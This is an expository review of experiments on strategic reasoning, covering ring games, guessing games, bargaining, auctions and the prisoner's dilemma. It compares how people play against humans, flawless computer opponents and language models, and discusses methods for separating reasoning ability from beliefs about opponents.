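Against the computers, 66% of the 74 students classified as equilibrium types in the ring games also guessed 1 in all three guessing games. Against the recorded choices, only 38% of the equilibrium types did, and 58% were classified as types who avoid dominated choices. This difference arose partly because more students overall guessed 1 against the computers, and because the equilibrium was often not the best response to the recorded choices.

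The 66% amounts to 49 students, while 52 had the top revealed rationality score in both families. Almost everyone with the top score in both therefore played the equilibrium in every game, rather than just guessing low enough to get a four.

Not all students of the middle type stayed at the same level across games. Of the 217 who avoided dominated choices in the ring games but did not solve them, 41 picked a dominated number in at least one guessing game against the computers, and another 36 got the top score in those games.

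### Is there a scale below the top?

The Taiwanese data support dividing people into those who solve these games and those who don't, but give much weaker support for treating a score of two as a sign of more ability than a score of one. Students with those two scores in the ring games had almost the same average in the guessing games (1.5 and 1.4).

The students who scored three in the ring games are the main evidence for a finer scale, because they averaged 2.1 in the guessing games and eight of the 25 got the top score there. But some of them may have solved the ring games and made one careless choice as player 1.

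Even top scores often did not carry over from one family of games to the other. Against the computers, 52 students got the top score in both families, 58 in only one, and 183 in neither. A researcher who used only one family would have counted many students as having solved the problem when they failed in the other family, or as having failed when they solved it there.

The cognitive tests also fit a coarse scale. In the games against computers, equilibrium types scored higher on the reflection test and the look-ahead task than types who avoid dominated choices. In the guessing games, students who avoided dominated numbers also scored higher on the reflection test than those who didn't. So there may be a real difference between never making a dominated choice and occasionally making one, and another between solving the game and not solving it. A scale from zero to four implies more distinctions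 than these two.

A person's style of play may carry over between games even when their level doesn't. Of the 29 students who scored one and always chose the secure action in the ring games against recorded choices, 20 also relied on secure actions in the positions they couldn't solve against the computers. Only 22 of the other 118 students who scored one did so. The guessing games have no secure action, and Chen and colleagues found no significant difference in those games between cautious students and others with the same ring score. Ring games may therefore measure some things that guessing games don't.

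More measurements of each person could show whether the middle of the scale is missing or just hard to detect. An experimenter could give people two sets of ring games and two sets of guessing games, all against the same flawless computers. If those who scored two in the first set of ring games also scored two in the second, but not in the guessing games, their level would be real but specific to ring games. If they didn't score two again in the second set of ring games, the score would be mostly noise.

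Some other tasks seem to draw on a common ability, since students in Leipzig who won more race games also solved more dirty-faces puzzles. Researchers could also check whether people's explanations, as well as their choices, are stable across games, using the messages between teammates that Wang and colleagues collected in beauty contests and 11–20 games.

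## Whether people play a machine as they would play a person

A subject's score may apply only to play against computers, even if it stays the same across games. She may be less generous to a machine than to a person, try less hard against it, or not believe what she is told about it. Any of these could change her choices without changing how deeply she can reason.

Scores against computers help predict how people play each other, as they did in Adelaide. An older bargaining experiment shows in more detail what changes when a computer replaces a person.

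### Bargaining with robots

In *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction* (2002), Johnson, Camerer and colleagues had people divide money in up to three rounds. The first player offered the second a share of $5.00. If the second player refused, the sum shrank to $2.50 and the second player made an offer. If the first player refused that, the sum shrank to $1.25 and the first player made the last offer. If the second player refused again, both got nothing.

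Players who care only about money can solve this game by backward induction, working back from the last round. In round three, the first player could keep almost all of the $1.25. In round two, the second player must therefore offer her $1.25, which leaves him with $1.25. So in round one she needs to offer him only $1.25, and she keeps $3.75.

| Opponent | Average offer | Above the equilibrium offer |
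|---|---|---|
| Other people | $2.11 | $0.86 |
| Robots known to play perfectly | $1.84 | $0.59 |
| The same robots, after a lesson in backward induction | $1.22 | –$0.03 |

Replacing human opponents with robots removed 27 cents (31%) of the 86-cent gap between offers and the equilibrium. The lesson removed the other 59 cents and lowered offers to 3 cents below the equilibrium.

The 27 cents could have several causes. Someone who offers less to a robot may see no reason to be fair to it, or may not fear that a low offer will provoke an angry refusal. She may also think further ahead because she knows the robot will.

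To find out how far people looked ahead, the experimenters hid the three sums in boxes on the screen. Participants could open the boxes as often as they liked, one at a time, and the sums varied slightly from game to game. Backward induction starts with the third sum, so someone who has never seen it can't have worked out the equilibrium, whoever she is playing. Crawford (2006) reports in *Look-ups as the Windows of the Strategic Soul* that 10% of the people who played each other never opened the third box, and 19% never opened the second. On average, this group spent 60% to 75% of their looking time on the first sum and only 5% to 10% on the third.

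The pattern of where participants looked changed only a little when robots replaced people. After the lesson, it came close to what backward induction requires, although nobody had taught them where to look. So most of the 27-cent difference probably came from motives and fears that people don't have with a machine, and little of it from deeper reasoning.

The offers would have been hard to interpret without this record. A selfish player who looks only one round ahead will notice that the other player can refuse and then try to keep the whole $2.50. So she would offer him $2.50 immediately, as would a player who wanted an equal split.

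The working-paper version, *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction* (1998), attributes most of the departure from equilibrium to limited computation and some of it to fairness. Crawford, in slides for a 2015 lecture, *Measuring cognition in economic decisions*, instead attributes roughly half of it to revenge motives and half to cognitive limits.

How much the lesson and the robots each lower offers may depend on which change comes first. When people who had taken the lesson bargained with people who hadn't, offers were around $1.68, about halfway between $1.25 and $2.11. If we count the lesson first and the robots second, each lowers offers by about 45 cents. This comparison is rough because the $1.68 may include offers from untrained people.

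The trained participants could do the reasoning, because they offered robots almost exactly the equilibrium amount. In games with untrained people, offers stayed well above that amount. The higher offers may not have been a mistake, since an untrained person might well refuse $1.25 out of $5.00. A perfect score against a computer shows that someone can find the equilibrium, but not that she will or should play it with people.

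### Ninety experiments with computer players

March (2019), in *The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 90 economic experiments with computer players. People generally behaved more selfishly and more rationally with computers than with each other.

In a public goods game, each player decides how much money to keep and how much to put into a pot that benefits everyone. Keeping everything earns a player the most, whatever the others do. When computers replace the other players, contributions fall by about half. Researchers usually attribute the remaining contributions to confusion, since no other person benefits from them. People who give less when playing with computers look more rational, but they may not have thought any harder.

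In other games, the computers mainly change what people expect. One experiment put a single person in a market with computers that she knew would trade at equilibrium, and prices strayed only half as far from the asset's true value as in markets made up of people. But in several auction experiments, people bid much the same whether the other bidders were people or computers. How differently people play against computers therefore depends heavily on the game, and a difference measured in ring games may be of little use for predicting the difference in bargaining or auctions.

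People also often learned to exploit the programs, even ones that adapted to them and that they knew little about. But in a market game where people beat many simple learning programs, they couldn't beat one that merely imitated successful play. Sophisticated trading programs also earned more than people in some auction markets.

March has several reservations about this evidence. Few of the experiments were designed to study how people treat machines, and only 54 of the 90 compared play with and without computers. In most, participants learned in detail what the program would do, which people rarely know about the software they deal with elsewhere.

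A detailed description of the computer's strategy may also lead participants to copy it, because they take it for the correct way to play. March suggests giving the computer a different role from the participant's, or explaining what it does but not the reasoning behind it. The second option wouldn't suit experiments on depth of reasoning, because it would leave participants nothing to work out.

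Participants may still be generous when they play a computer, because the experimenter keeps whatever the computer earns. In one public goods experiment, contributions rose when some participants received a computer's earnings. Announcing that nobody gets the computer's earnings would mostly solve this problem, although the experimenter still saves money when a participant plays badly.

### What the opponent is and how it behaves

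Replacing a person with a flawless computer changes both what the opponent is and how it plays. The Taiwanese experimenters used programs in both conditions, so only the opponent's behaviour changed. Bayer and Renou's games with human experts suggested that the opponent's behaviour matters, but not whether it is a machine.

In *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) had 1,847 people play the repeated prisoner's dilemma online. One group played each other, a second played a program that copied what earlier participants had done in similar situations, and a third played a program that had learned to maximize its own earnings. Everyone knew which kind of opponent they had.

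After each round, the game continued with a probability of 40%, 55% or 85%. Cooperating is more attractive when the game is likely to last, and the theory the researchers were testing puts the threshold at about 58% for these payoffs. Each person played ten repeated games, and the main analysis leaves out the first three. The table shows how many people cooperated in the opening round.

| Opponent | Continuation below the threshold | Continuation above it |
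|---|---|---|
| Another person | 47% | 77% |
| Program imitating people | 28% | 65% |
| Program maximizing its own earnings | 9% | 57% |

Below the threshold, people cooperated 19 percentage points less with a program that behaved like a person than with a person. They cooperated another 19 points less with the program that looked after its own earnings. So whether the opponent was a person or a program mattered about as much as how the program behaved.

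The first 19 points may not be entirely a reaction to machines, since some participants may have doubted that the program behaved like a person. Participants also took time to adjust. In the first game, more than half opened by cooperating, regardless of the opponent, and the differences grew as they played more games.

Above the threshold, the earnings-maximizing program always opened by cooperating, but only 57% of people did the same. Blonski and colleagues conclude that people responded more to its being a machine than to its friendly play. However, people averaged 87 points against this program while it averaged 56, and steady cooperation would have earned each side 90 a round. This suggests that some participants exploited the program and lost little by doing so. March found the same kind of exploitation in many other experiments.

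Ferraz and Houf (2026), in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, varied what people read about their opponent separately from the opponent they faced, without telling anyone anything false. Their 1,395 participants bid for a 100-point prize in an auction where both sides pay their final bid and only the higher bidder wins. People who read nothing about their opponent and faced a person reached a median price of 56 points.

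With the actual opponent held constant, telling people that it was or might be a person raised the price by 6.7 points, while telling them that it might be "an AI trained to play optimally" lowered the price by 8.8 points. Descriptions that mentioned just "an AI", or an AI trained to imitate people, had no detectable effect. Each session used a different description, so other differences between sessions could have contributed to these results.

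The imitating program made a large difference in the prisoner's dilemma, but its description made none in the auction, possibly because cooperation depends much more than bidding does on caring about or trusting the other player. If that's right, ring games and guessing games should be more like the auction, and what people read about the computer's skill should affect their play more than knowing that it's a computer.

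### Guessing against language models

In most of the experiments so far, players were told how the program would play. People playing against a commercial language model get no such description. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play the two-thirds game in groups of three, first with two other students and later with ChatGPT and Claude. The winner of each game got £3, and the students saw no results until the end.

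The average guess was 29 against people and 23 against the models. Half of the students guessed lower against the models, by 18 points on average, while 38% guessed higher, by 7 points. Three students guessed zero against people and 11 against the models.

Practice may explain part of the difference, because everyone played against people first. In three of the four sessions, students had already played several similar games before making the guess against people that was used in the comparison. In those three sessions, the average guess fell by only 4 points, which was not statistically significant. The increase in zeros was about as large as in the full sample but was no longer significant at the 5% level.

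The students explained their guesses against the models in their own words. Of the 11 who chose zero, six said the models would be able to reason their way to zero. Four expected the models to cooperate by choosing zero so that everyone would share the prize, and one expected the models to cooperate at least with each other. The students gave these explanations after choosing and were not paid for them, so some may be justifications they thought of later. In a paid task, the students also predicted other players' guesses, but only those of human players.

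Both models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, had in fact chosen 50. If a student had known this, the number that exactly hit two-thirds of the average would have solved

g = (2/3) × (g + 50 + 50) / 3,

which gives 28.6. A student with perfect knowledge of the models would thus have looked like a level-1 player, while one who greatly overestimated them would have guessed zero and looked like a very deep reasoner. Both would have won. Every guess below 50 beats two guesses of 50, since even a guess of zero makes the target 22, which is closer to 0 than to 50.

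When students don't know what rule a computer opponent follows, the problem that computer opponents were supposed to solve returns, because a student's guess may reflect her opinion of the other players rather than her own ability. The instructions described the opponent as an "advanced" language model but did not say how it would play, so students had to predict that themselves. Their predictions may also change as they hear about newer models, even if their own reasoning stays the same.

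Barak and Costa-Gomes included a control task that removed this uncertainty. Each student played with eight computers that had picked numbers at random, saw all eight numbers before choosing, and could use a calculator. Fifty-nine of the 72 students found the best response. The other 13 failed even though they had nothing to predict, so some of the odd guesses in the main games were probably mistakes in working out the target. The success rate was much higher than in New York, where students who faced random computers had to work out the average themselves.

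It isn't clear that people generally expect language models to reason more deeply than humans do. Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026), in *Not Yet*, ran three tournaments of a game in which two candidates each spread 100 campaign trips over nine states and try to win more states than the other. About 205 people had valid entries in each tournament. The first had only human players, the second added a few language models, and the third had as many entries from models as from people. People hardly changed their strategies from one tournament to the next.

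This contradicts the guessing experiment less than it seems to. A person who thinks that models are cleverer knows to go lower in the guessing game, but doesn't know which way to adjust in the campaign game, where no choice is best against all sensible opponents. The incentives were also weak. The prizes were signed books and a lunch with one of the researchers, so many entrants may not have thought it worth designing three strategies.

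People's expectations of a model also change when they can talk to it. In an experiment by Anwar and Georgalos (2026) with 234 people, those who played the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a chatbot cooperated 49% of the time without communication. A single chat before the first round raised this to 84%. The chatbot was a machine in both cases, so people's reluctance to cooperate with machines can't be a fixed amount that an experimenter could subtract from a result.

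### Disbelief

Experimenters can announce the computer's rule to control what participants believe about their opponent, but this works only if participants believe the announcement. After the last round of Ferraz and Houf's experiment, participants guessed whether they had faced a person or an AI, and earned 15 pence if they were right. Of those who had been truthfully told that their opponent was definitely a person, 61% guessed that it was an AI. About 90% of those who faced a program guessed correctly.

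So people readily believe that they are playing a machine, but more often doubt that they are playing a person. If many people in the human condition of an experiment that compares the two suspect that they are facing a program, the difference between the conditions will understate the effect of replacing people with computers. The problem is probably worse online than in a laboratory, where participants can see the others in the room. Participants made their guesses after 30 rounds, so the guesses don't show what they believed at the start.

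It is easier to believe that an opponent is a computer than that it reasons perfectly. The best evidence that people can believe in its perfect reasoning comes from trained subjects. The bargainers who had taken the lesson would have offered robots more than $1.22 if they had seriously doubted that a robot would accept the equilibrium offer. Costa-Gomes and Crawford's trained subjects mostly made the exact guesses that were best against their computer opponents, so they too must have largely believed what they had read. But a lesson may make the description more convincing, so untrained people could be more sceptical.

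Asking untrained people to predict the computer's choice is an unreliable way to test whether they believe the description of how it plays, because a wrong prediction could also mean that they can't work out what follows from the description. An experimenter could instead offer a bet that the computer will make the choice its rule requires, without saying what that choice is. A participant who prefers to bet on a coin toss doesn't believe that the computer follows the rule, regardless of how well she reasons.

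### Giving up against an unbeatable opponent

People might also put less effort into a game against a machine, especially one they can't outthink. This would have been more tempting in the Taiwanese guessing games, where an extra step of reasoning earned players little. March cites an auction experiment in which mistakes cost people very little, particularly when they bid against computers.

The clearest evidence of lower effort comes from an experiment by Corgnet and colleagues, which March describes. People worked less hard in a team that included a computer, especially when the team shared its pay. They may have felt they owed less to a machine than to a colleague. That reason doesn't apply to a guessing game, where a participant works only for herself.

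Ferraz and Houf suggest that describing the opponent as an AI trained to play optimally may make it look futile to push the price up. In their exploratory analysis, people who had read this description raised their own bids less often when they were already ahead. When they were behind, they answered the opponent's bids about as often and as quickly as other people did. In an auction where both sides pay, raising your own bid while you're ahead costs money, so it can be sensible to stop, and people who bid less weren't necessarily thinking less.

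There is also other evidence, which shows little sign that people stop thinking when they face a machine. Griessinger and colleagues found no significant difference in earnings between people who played each other and people who played programs. The sophistication of their learning was also similar, with a slight tendency to be higher against the programs. But people could beat these programs, and the two experiments had different participants.

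The bargaining robots were closer to an unbeatable opponent. The record of which boxes people opened shows effort more directly than their offers do. If people had given up against the robots, they should have looked less at the later sums, which they already neglected when they played each other, but how much they looked changed only slightly. This suggests that most people used the same limited method against robots and people, although it can't rule out that a few stopped trying.

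Raising the stakes would be a stronger test of whether people give up more easily against a flawless computer. An experimenter could have people play the same guessing games against the computer and against replayed human choices, once for a small prize and once for a large one. If people do give up more easily against the computer, the larger prize should raise their scores more there than against the replayed choices. If it raised scores equally in both, lack of effort would still matter, but it wouldn't be specific to playing a flawless computer.

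## Ways to separate ability from belief without a computer opponent

People who face a flawless computer may disbelieve what they read about it or give up trying to match it. To avoid these problems, researchers can remove the opponent, make a human opponent easier to predict, teach subjects the solution and see whether their choices change, or ask subjects what they were thinking.

### Choosing for both players

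A subject can't have doubts about the other player if she makes that player's choice herself. Bosch-Rosa and Meissner (2017), in *A diagnosis on the relationship between equilibrium play, stated beliefs, and best responses*, gave 80 subjects in Berlin a guessing game for one person. Each subject picked two numbers, x and y, from 0 to 100. The target was two-thirds of their average, which is a third of their sum, and each number earned €1 minus 5 cents for every unit between it and the target. A subject's earnings in euros were therefore

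2 − 0.05 × |x − (x + y)/3| − 0.05 × |y − (x + y)/3|,

or nothing if this was negative. Both numbers can hit the target only if they are equal, and the only number that equals two-thirds of itself is zero. The best choice is therefore two zeros, which earn €2.

Only 25 of the 80 subjects (31%) chose two zeros. The other 69% missed the solution even though they had no opponent to misjudge. Five of them came very close, choosing two numbers below 2, and choosing 1 twice cost only about 3 cents.

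The method works here because the pair of numbers that earns one person the most is also the equilibrium of the two-person game. It would fail in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is each player's dominant choice but one person who collected both players' earnings should cooperate in both roles. She would seem to have missed the equilibrium, even though she had simply chosen the option that paid more.

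The subjects then played the same guessing game with another person, where the best response is half of the other's number. Of the 25 who had solved the one-player game, 24 chose zero, which cost them almost nothing. Earnings fall by the same amount for each unit of distance from the best response, so the best guess is about half of the *median* choice. The median was 2, so the best guess was about 1. Bosch-Rosa and Meissner calculate that a number near 9 would have earned the most, which would suggest that these subjects reasoned too far, but their calculation uses the average choice instead of the median.

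These guesses were lower than usual, and they did not cluster at 25 and 12.5, the level-1 and level-2 guesses. The one-player game had probably taught subjects how the two-player game works. Forty of them also predicted the choices of people who had not played the one-player game, and on the whole they expected only slightly higher numbers. An experimenter who uses this method should therefore run the one-player game after the main games, or with different people.

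In a one-player game, subjects have no description of a computer opponent to disbelieve and no opponent to give up against. But they can solve the game with the algebra above, without thinking about what anyone else is thinking, so the game tests whether they understand the payoffs and can't measure how many steps of "I think that you think" they take.

### Letting one player move last

In *Does Level-k Behavior Imply Level-k Thinking?*, Jin (2018) kept human opponents and changed the order of moves in ring games. The analysis covers 179 Berkeley undergraduates, who played some ring games where everyone chose at once and others where one player chose last. Having one person choose for everybody wouldn't work in these games, because that person could earn more by departing from equilibrium. In one game, the four players earn a total of 88 in equilibrium, but one person choosing for all four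 could earn 128.

Suppose Ann makes the equilibrium choices as players 4 and 3 but not as player 2. She may be unable to work through three payoff tables, or she may be able to but doubt that player 3 will think about player 4's payoffs.

If player 3 instead chooses last, after seeing what everyone else has done, he no longer has to predict player 4's choice and only needs to pick the best response to it. Ann's choices as player 3 suggest that she trusts other people to be rational, so she should trust him to do this. She still has to work through the same three tables. If she now makes the equilibrium choice as player 2, it was doubts about player 3 that kept her from making it before. If she still doesn't, Jin concludes that she has reached the limit of her ability.

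In one pair of games, player 4's dominant choice is b in the first game and c in the second. Player 3 sees this choice, and his best response is c in the first game and a in the second. Given the payoffs, Ann should then choose a in the first game and b in the second, as long as she thinks player 3 is at least 58% likely to make the predicted choice. About 96% of the students who moved last as player 3 picked the best response, so Ann would have to be very pessimistic about player 3 to justify choosing differently.

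| Order when everyone chose at once | Students | Limited by ability | Held back by beliefs | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 50 | 21 | 21 | 8 |
| Third | 39 | 20 | 15 | 4 |

The test for third-order students was whether they could make the equilibrium choice as player 1 when player 2 or player 3 moved last. Overall, ability limited 46% of the 89 students and beliefs limited 40%.

Jin regards the share limited by ability as a lower bound. When player 3 moves last, Ann doesn't have to imagine what he thinks about player 4. A student who can work through the tables but can't do that extra reasoning would therefore succeed in the sequential game, and Jin would attribute her earlier failure to her beliefs.

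Careless mistakes could bias the estimate in the opposite direction, because only two choices distinguish second-order students limited by ability from those limited by beliefs.

Scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test provide some independent support. Among the second-order students, those limited by their beliefs scored much higher than those limited by their ability. Among the third-order students, the two groups' scores did not differ significantly.

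The method controls beliefs without asking anyone to imagine a player who reasons perfectly. But it can't classify first-order students, who may not trust even the last player to choose sensibly. It would also need a fifth player to classify fourth-order students.

### Responding to payoffs without trusting others to be rational

A person may think about her opponents' payoffs without being sure that her opponents will respond rationally to those payoffs. Friedenberg, Kets and Kneeland (2016), in *Bounded Reasoning*, looked for such people in the data from Kneeland's original ring games. They call a player cognitive if she has some method for playing the game, such as a rule of thumb, and rational if she makes the best response to her own beliefs. A subject's cognitive bound is how far she can continue the chain "I have a method, I believe you have one, I believe you believe I have one".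 Her rationality bound is how far she continues the chain "I am rational, I believe you are rational, I believe you believe I am rational".

The two bounds can differ, as they do for the player whose opponent might have a lucky number. She changed her choices when his payoffs changed, but she did not make the equilibrium choices, so she had thought about his payoffs without being certain that he was rational.

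Friedenberg and colleagues found a cognitive bound of one for 12% of subjects, two for 22%, three for 28% and at least four for 38%. In the last group, 54% had a rationality bound lower than their cognitive bound. The published percentages imply that about 31% of all subjects had such a gap, so beliefs limited at least that many. The others were not necessarily limited by ability, because the method detects only gaps that show up in choices.

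Friedenberg and Kneeland later ran an experiment designed for this test and found a gap for 159 of the 267 subjects they could classify. Some of these gaps may have come from mistakes. A subject who ignores other players' payoffs should make the same choice twice in each of three positions, for six choices in total. If she makes a mistake in one choice out of twenty, she has a 26% chance of making at least one in those six, and even one could look like a response to someone else's payoffs.

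To check whether mistakes could explain the gaps, Friedenberg and Kneeland ran two versions of the games that differed only in the payoffs of the player with the dominant choice. The equilibrium and the other players' payoffs were the same in both, so mistakes alone should have produced the same pattern of choices. But the patterns differed significantly, with gaps for 67% of subjects in one version and 51% in the other. Mistakes therefore can't explain the whole result, though they may account for some of the gaps.

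Earnings also suggest that many of these subjects chose deliberately. Among those who responded to payoffs all the way round the ring, subjects with a gap would have earned an average of £14.61 against the choices people actually made, compared with £13.31 for those who played the equilibrium in every position.

Friedenberg and Kneeland found a gap for 73% of subjects with a rationality bound of two or three, while Jin attributed only 40% of failures at those orders to beliefs. The two methods measure different abilities. In the first, anyone who responds to distant payoffs counts as able, even if they follow a crude rule, but Jin's students had to find the best response.

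### Teaching the solution

Alaoui and Penta proposed another test, the tutorial method. If a person already understands a game and chooses a shallow strategy only because she expects little of her opponent, explaining the solution shouldn't change her choice against the same kind of opponent. If she goes deeper after the explanation, her own understanding must have been limiting her. Alaoui, Janezic and Penta (2020) later published the study.

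The experiment used the 11–20 game with tokens worth 5 euro cents and added one rule, which gave both players 10 extra tokens if they asked for the same number. This rule makes 11 the best response to 11, so the chain of best responses stops there instead of returning to 20.

In the first part, 80 students in Barcelona knew whether their opponent belonged to the stronger or the weaker of two groups. Some sessions compared students of mathematics and sciences with humanities students, and others compared high and low scorers on a test. After playing, the students read an explanation of why infinitely sophisticated players would choose 11, then played against people who had not read it. In the second part, 60 students did much the same without any group labels.

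| Student | Opponent | Average change after the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger group | Stronger group | –0.71 |
| Stronger group | Weaker group | not significant |
| Weaker group | Stronger group | –1.92 |
| Weaker group | Weaker group | –0.85 |
| No label | No label | not significant |

The explanation made the most difference to students who faced opponents they considered stronger than themselves. This fits Alaoui and Penta's model of costly reasoning, in which people use all the steps they can manage against someone they think can reason at least as far. But an average change doesn't show how many students were limited by ability. An average drop of 0.85 could mean that 85% of them went down by one number, or that 17% went down by five.

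The explanation may also have changed what students expected of their opponents. A student who has just learned why 11 is the solution may struggle to imagine that others don't see it. She would then choose a lower number even if she had understood the game before. A computer opponent with an announced rule avoids this problem, though describing the rule may teach her something too.

### Raising one player's stakes

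In the model, people also reason further when they have more to gain. Suppose Ann takes three steps of reasoning when the bonus is small. With a larger bonus she takes six, and sees that Bob, whose bonus is still small, would play at level 4, so she plays at level 5. If Bob's bonus rises too, she expects him to reason further and uses all six steps.

Alaoui and Penta tested this with the 60 unlabelled students by raising the bonus for undercutting from 20 to 80 tokens. To keep a student's beliefs about her opponent the same, they first raised only her own bonus and matched her with a number that someone had chosen in a game where both bonuses were small. The students chose lower numbers than before (p = 0.054). When they raised the opponent's bonus too, the average fell by another 0.55 (p = 0.023), so students seemed to consider how much incentive their opponent had to think.

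The first of these results is hard to reconcile with the tutorial, which made no significant difference to the same 60 students. In the model, a larger bonus for Ann alone can change her choice only if ability was limiting her.

A larger bonus may lead a student who isn't sure what her opponent will do to choose a lower number, even if she thinks no harder. Asking for 17 instead of 19 gives up 2 tokens. Ignoring ties, this pays off only if it raises her chance of undercutting her opponent by more than 10 percentage points when the bonus is 20, or by more than 2.5 points when it is 80.

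### Messages between teammates

In 2014, Konrad Burchardi and Stefan Penczynski introduced a way to record people's reasoning as they play. Two people form a team and share its earnings. Each suggests a choice and writes one message to persuade the other. After reading each other's messages, both make a final choice, and the computer picks one at random. A message is the only way to influence a teammate, so players have a good reason to explain themselves.

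Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment and extended it to versions of the 11–20 game. Research assistants read each message and recorded the fewest and the most steps of reasoning that would fit it. In the two-thirds game, no message clearly required more than two steps.

The messages were most useful in a version of the 11–20 game where players choose from a row of boxes. From left to right, the boxes are numbered 19 down to 11, then 20, and a player earns the bonus by picking the box immediately to the left of the other player's. Someone who expects the other to pick 20 should pick 11, a player one level deeper picks 12, and a player who picks 19 appears to be at level 9. Forty-seven of the 72 students chose 19 or 20, and 34 of them wrote about securing a safe payoff. A researcher who saw only the choices might have mistaken this caution for very deep reasoning.

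Levels taken from messages also correlated somewhat better between games than choices did. Choices in the two-thirds game and this version of the 11–20 game were almost uncorrelated (–0.02). The levels that the assistants assigned had a correlation of 0.26 using the fewest steps (p = 0.096) and 0.27 using the most (p = 0.055). This is weak evidence, and the correlations are only about half of the 0.52 between games against computers in Taiwan.

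Messages also show only the reasoning people used, which may be less than they were capable of. After the teammates read each other's messages, the average guess fell from 36.6 to 31.4. If they had averaged their suggestions, it would have stayed the same, so some students probably accepted an argument they had not thought of themselves.

### Stated beliefs

Researchers can ask people what they expect others to do, then check whether each person's choice is a good response to those expectations. Gill and Rosokha did this with 394 students who played the repeated prisoner's dilemma 25 times. Each time, a student chose one of ten plans, such as always defecting or copying the other player's last move. In the first and last games, she also estimated what percentage of people would choose each plan, and earned more for accurate estimates.

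Gill and Rosokha classified a student as level 1 if she thought the others were about equally likely to choose any of the ten plans, and chose a plan that did well against that mixture. They classified her as level 2 if she expected the others to choose plans that suit level 1 players, and chose a plan that did well against those.

| Classification | First game | Last game |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 only | 14.7% | 7.6% |
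| Level 2 only | 20.1% | 32.7% |
| Fits both | 34.5% | 25.6% |
| Fits neither | 30.7% | 34.1% |

Even when both their beliefs and their choices were considered, about a third of the students fitted neither level 1 nor level 2. Students who did better on a visual reasoning test were more likely to be at level 2 than at level 1.

This link with ability shows why stated beliefs can't fully separate ability from belief. A student who says all ten plans are equally likely may have considered the other players and decided they are unpredictable, or she may have no idea how to predict them. In the second case, her shallow belief results from limited ability. The Berlin experiment also suggests that beliefs depend on ability, since subjects who earned more in the one-player game predicted other people's numbers more accurately. An announced computer rule reduces this problem because the experimenter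 knows what the subject should expect.

### How many people are limited by ability?

The closest agreement with the computer experiments comes from the guessing games. In Berlin, 31% of subjects solved the one-player game, and in Taiwan, 30% of students got the top score in guessing games against flawless computers. The rates were similar even though only the Taiwanese students had to think about an opponent, so the main difficulty in both experiments may have been working through the numerical reasoning. But the samples and scoring differed, so the match could be partly a coincidence.

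In ring games, the methods give similar estimates of how much doubts about other people matter. When player 3 moved last, the share of Berkeley students who made the equilibrium choice as player 2 rose from 55% to 68%. In Taiwan, replacing the recorded human choices with flawless computers raised the share making that choice from 23% to 37%.

The share of people who still fail once those doubts are gone was 32% in Berkeley and 63% in Taiwan. Students in Taiwan counted as succeeding only if they were right in both games, and the payoffs there made the equilibrium choices less attractive. Neither figure is therefore a good estimate of how many people in general can't do three steps of reasoning.

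In the 11–20 game, by contrast, the students in Barcelona showed no clear sign that ability was limiting them when no labels were used. The steps of reasoning in that game are easy, so most people may be able to take more of them than they think is worthwhile against an ordinary opponent.
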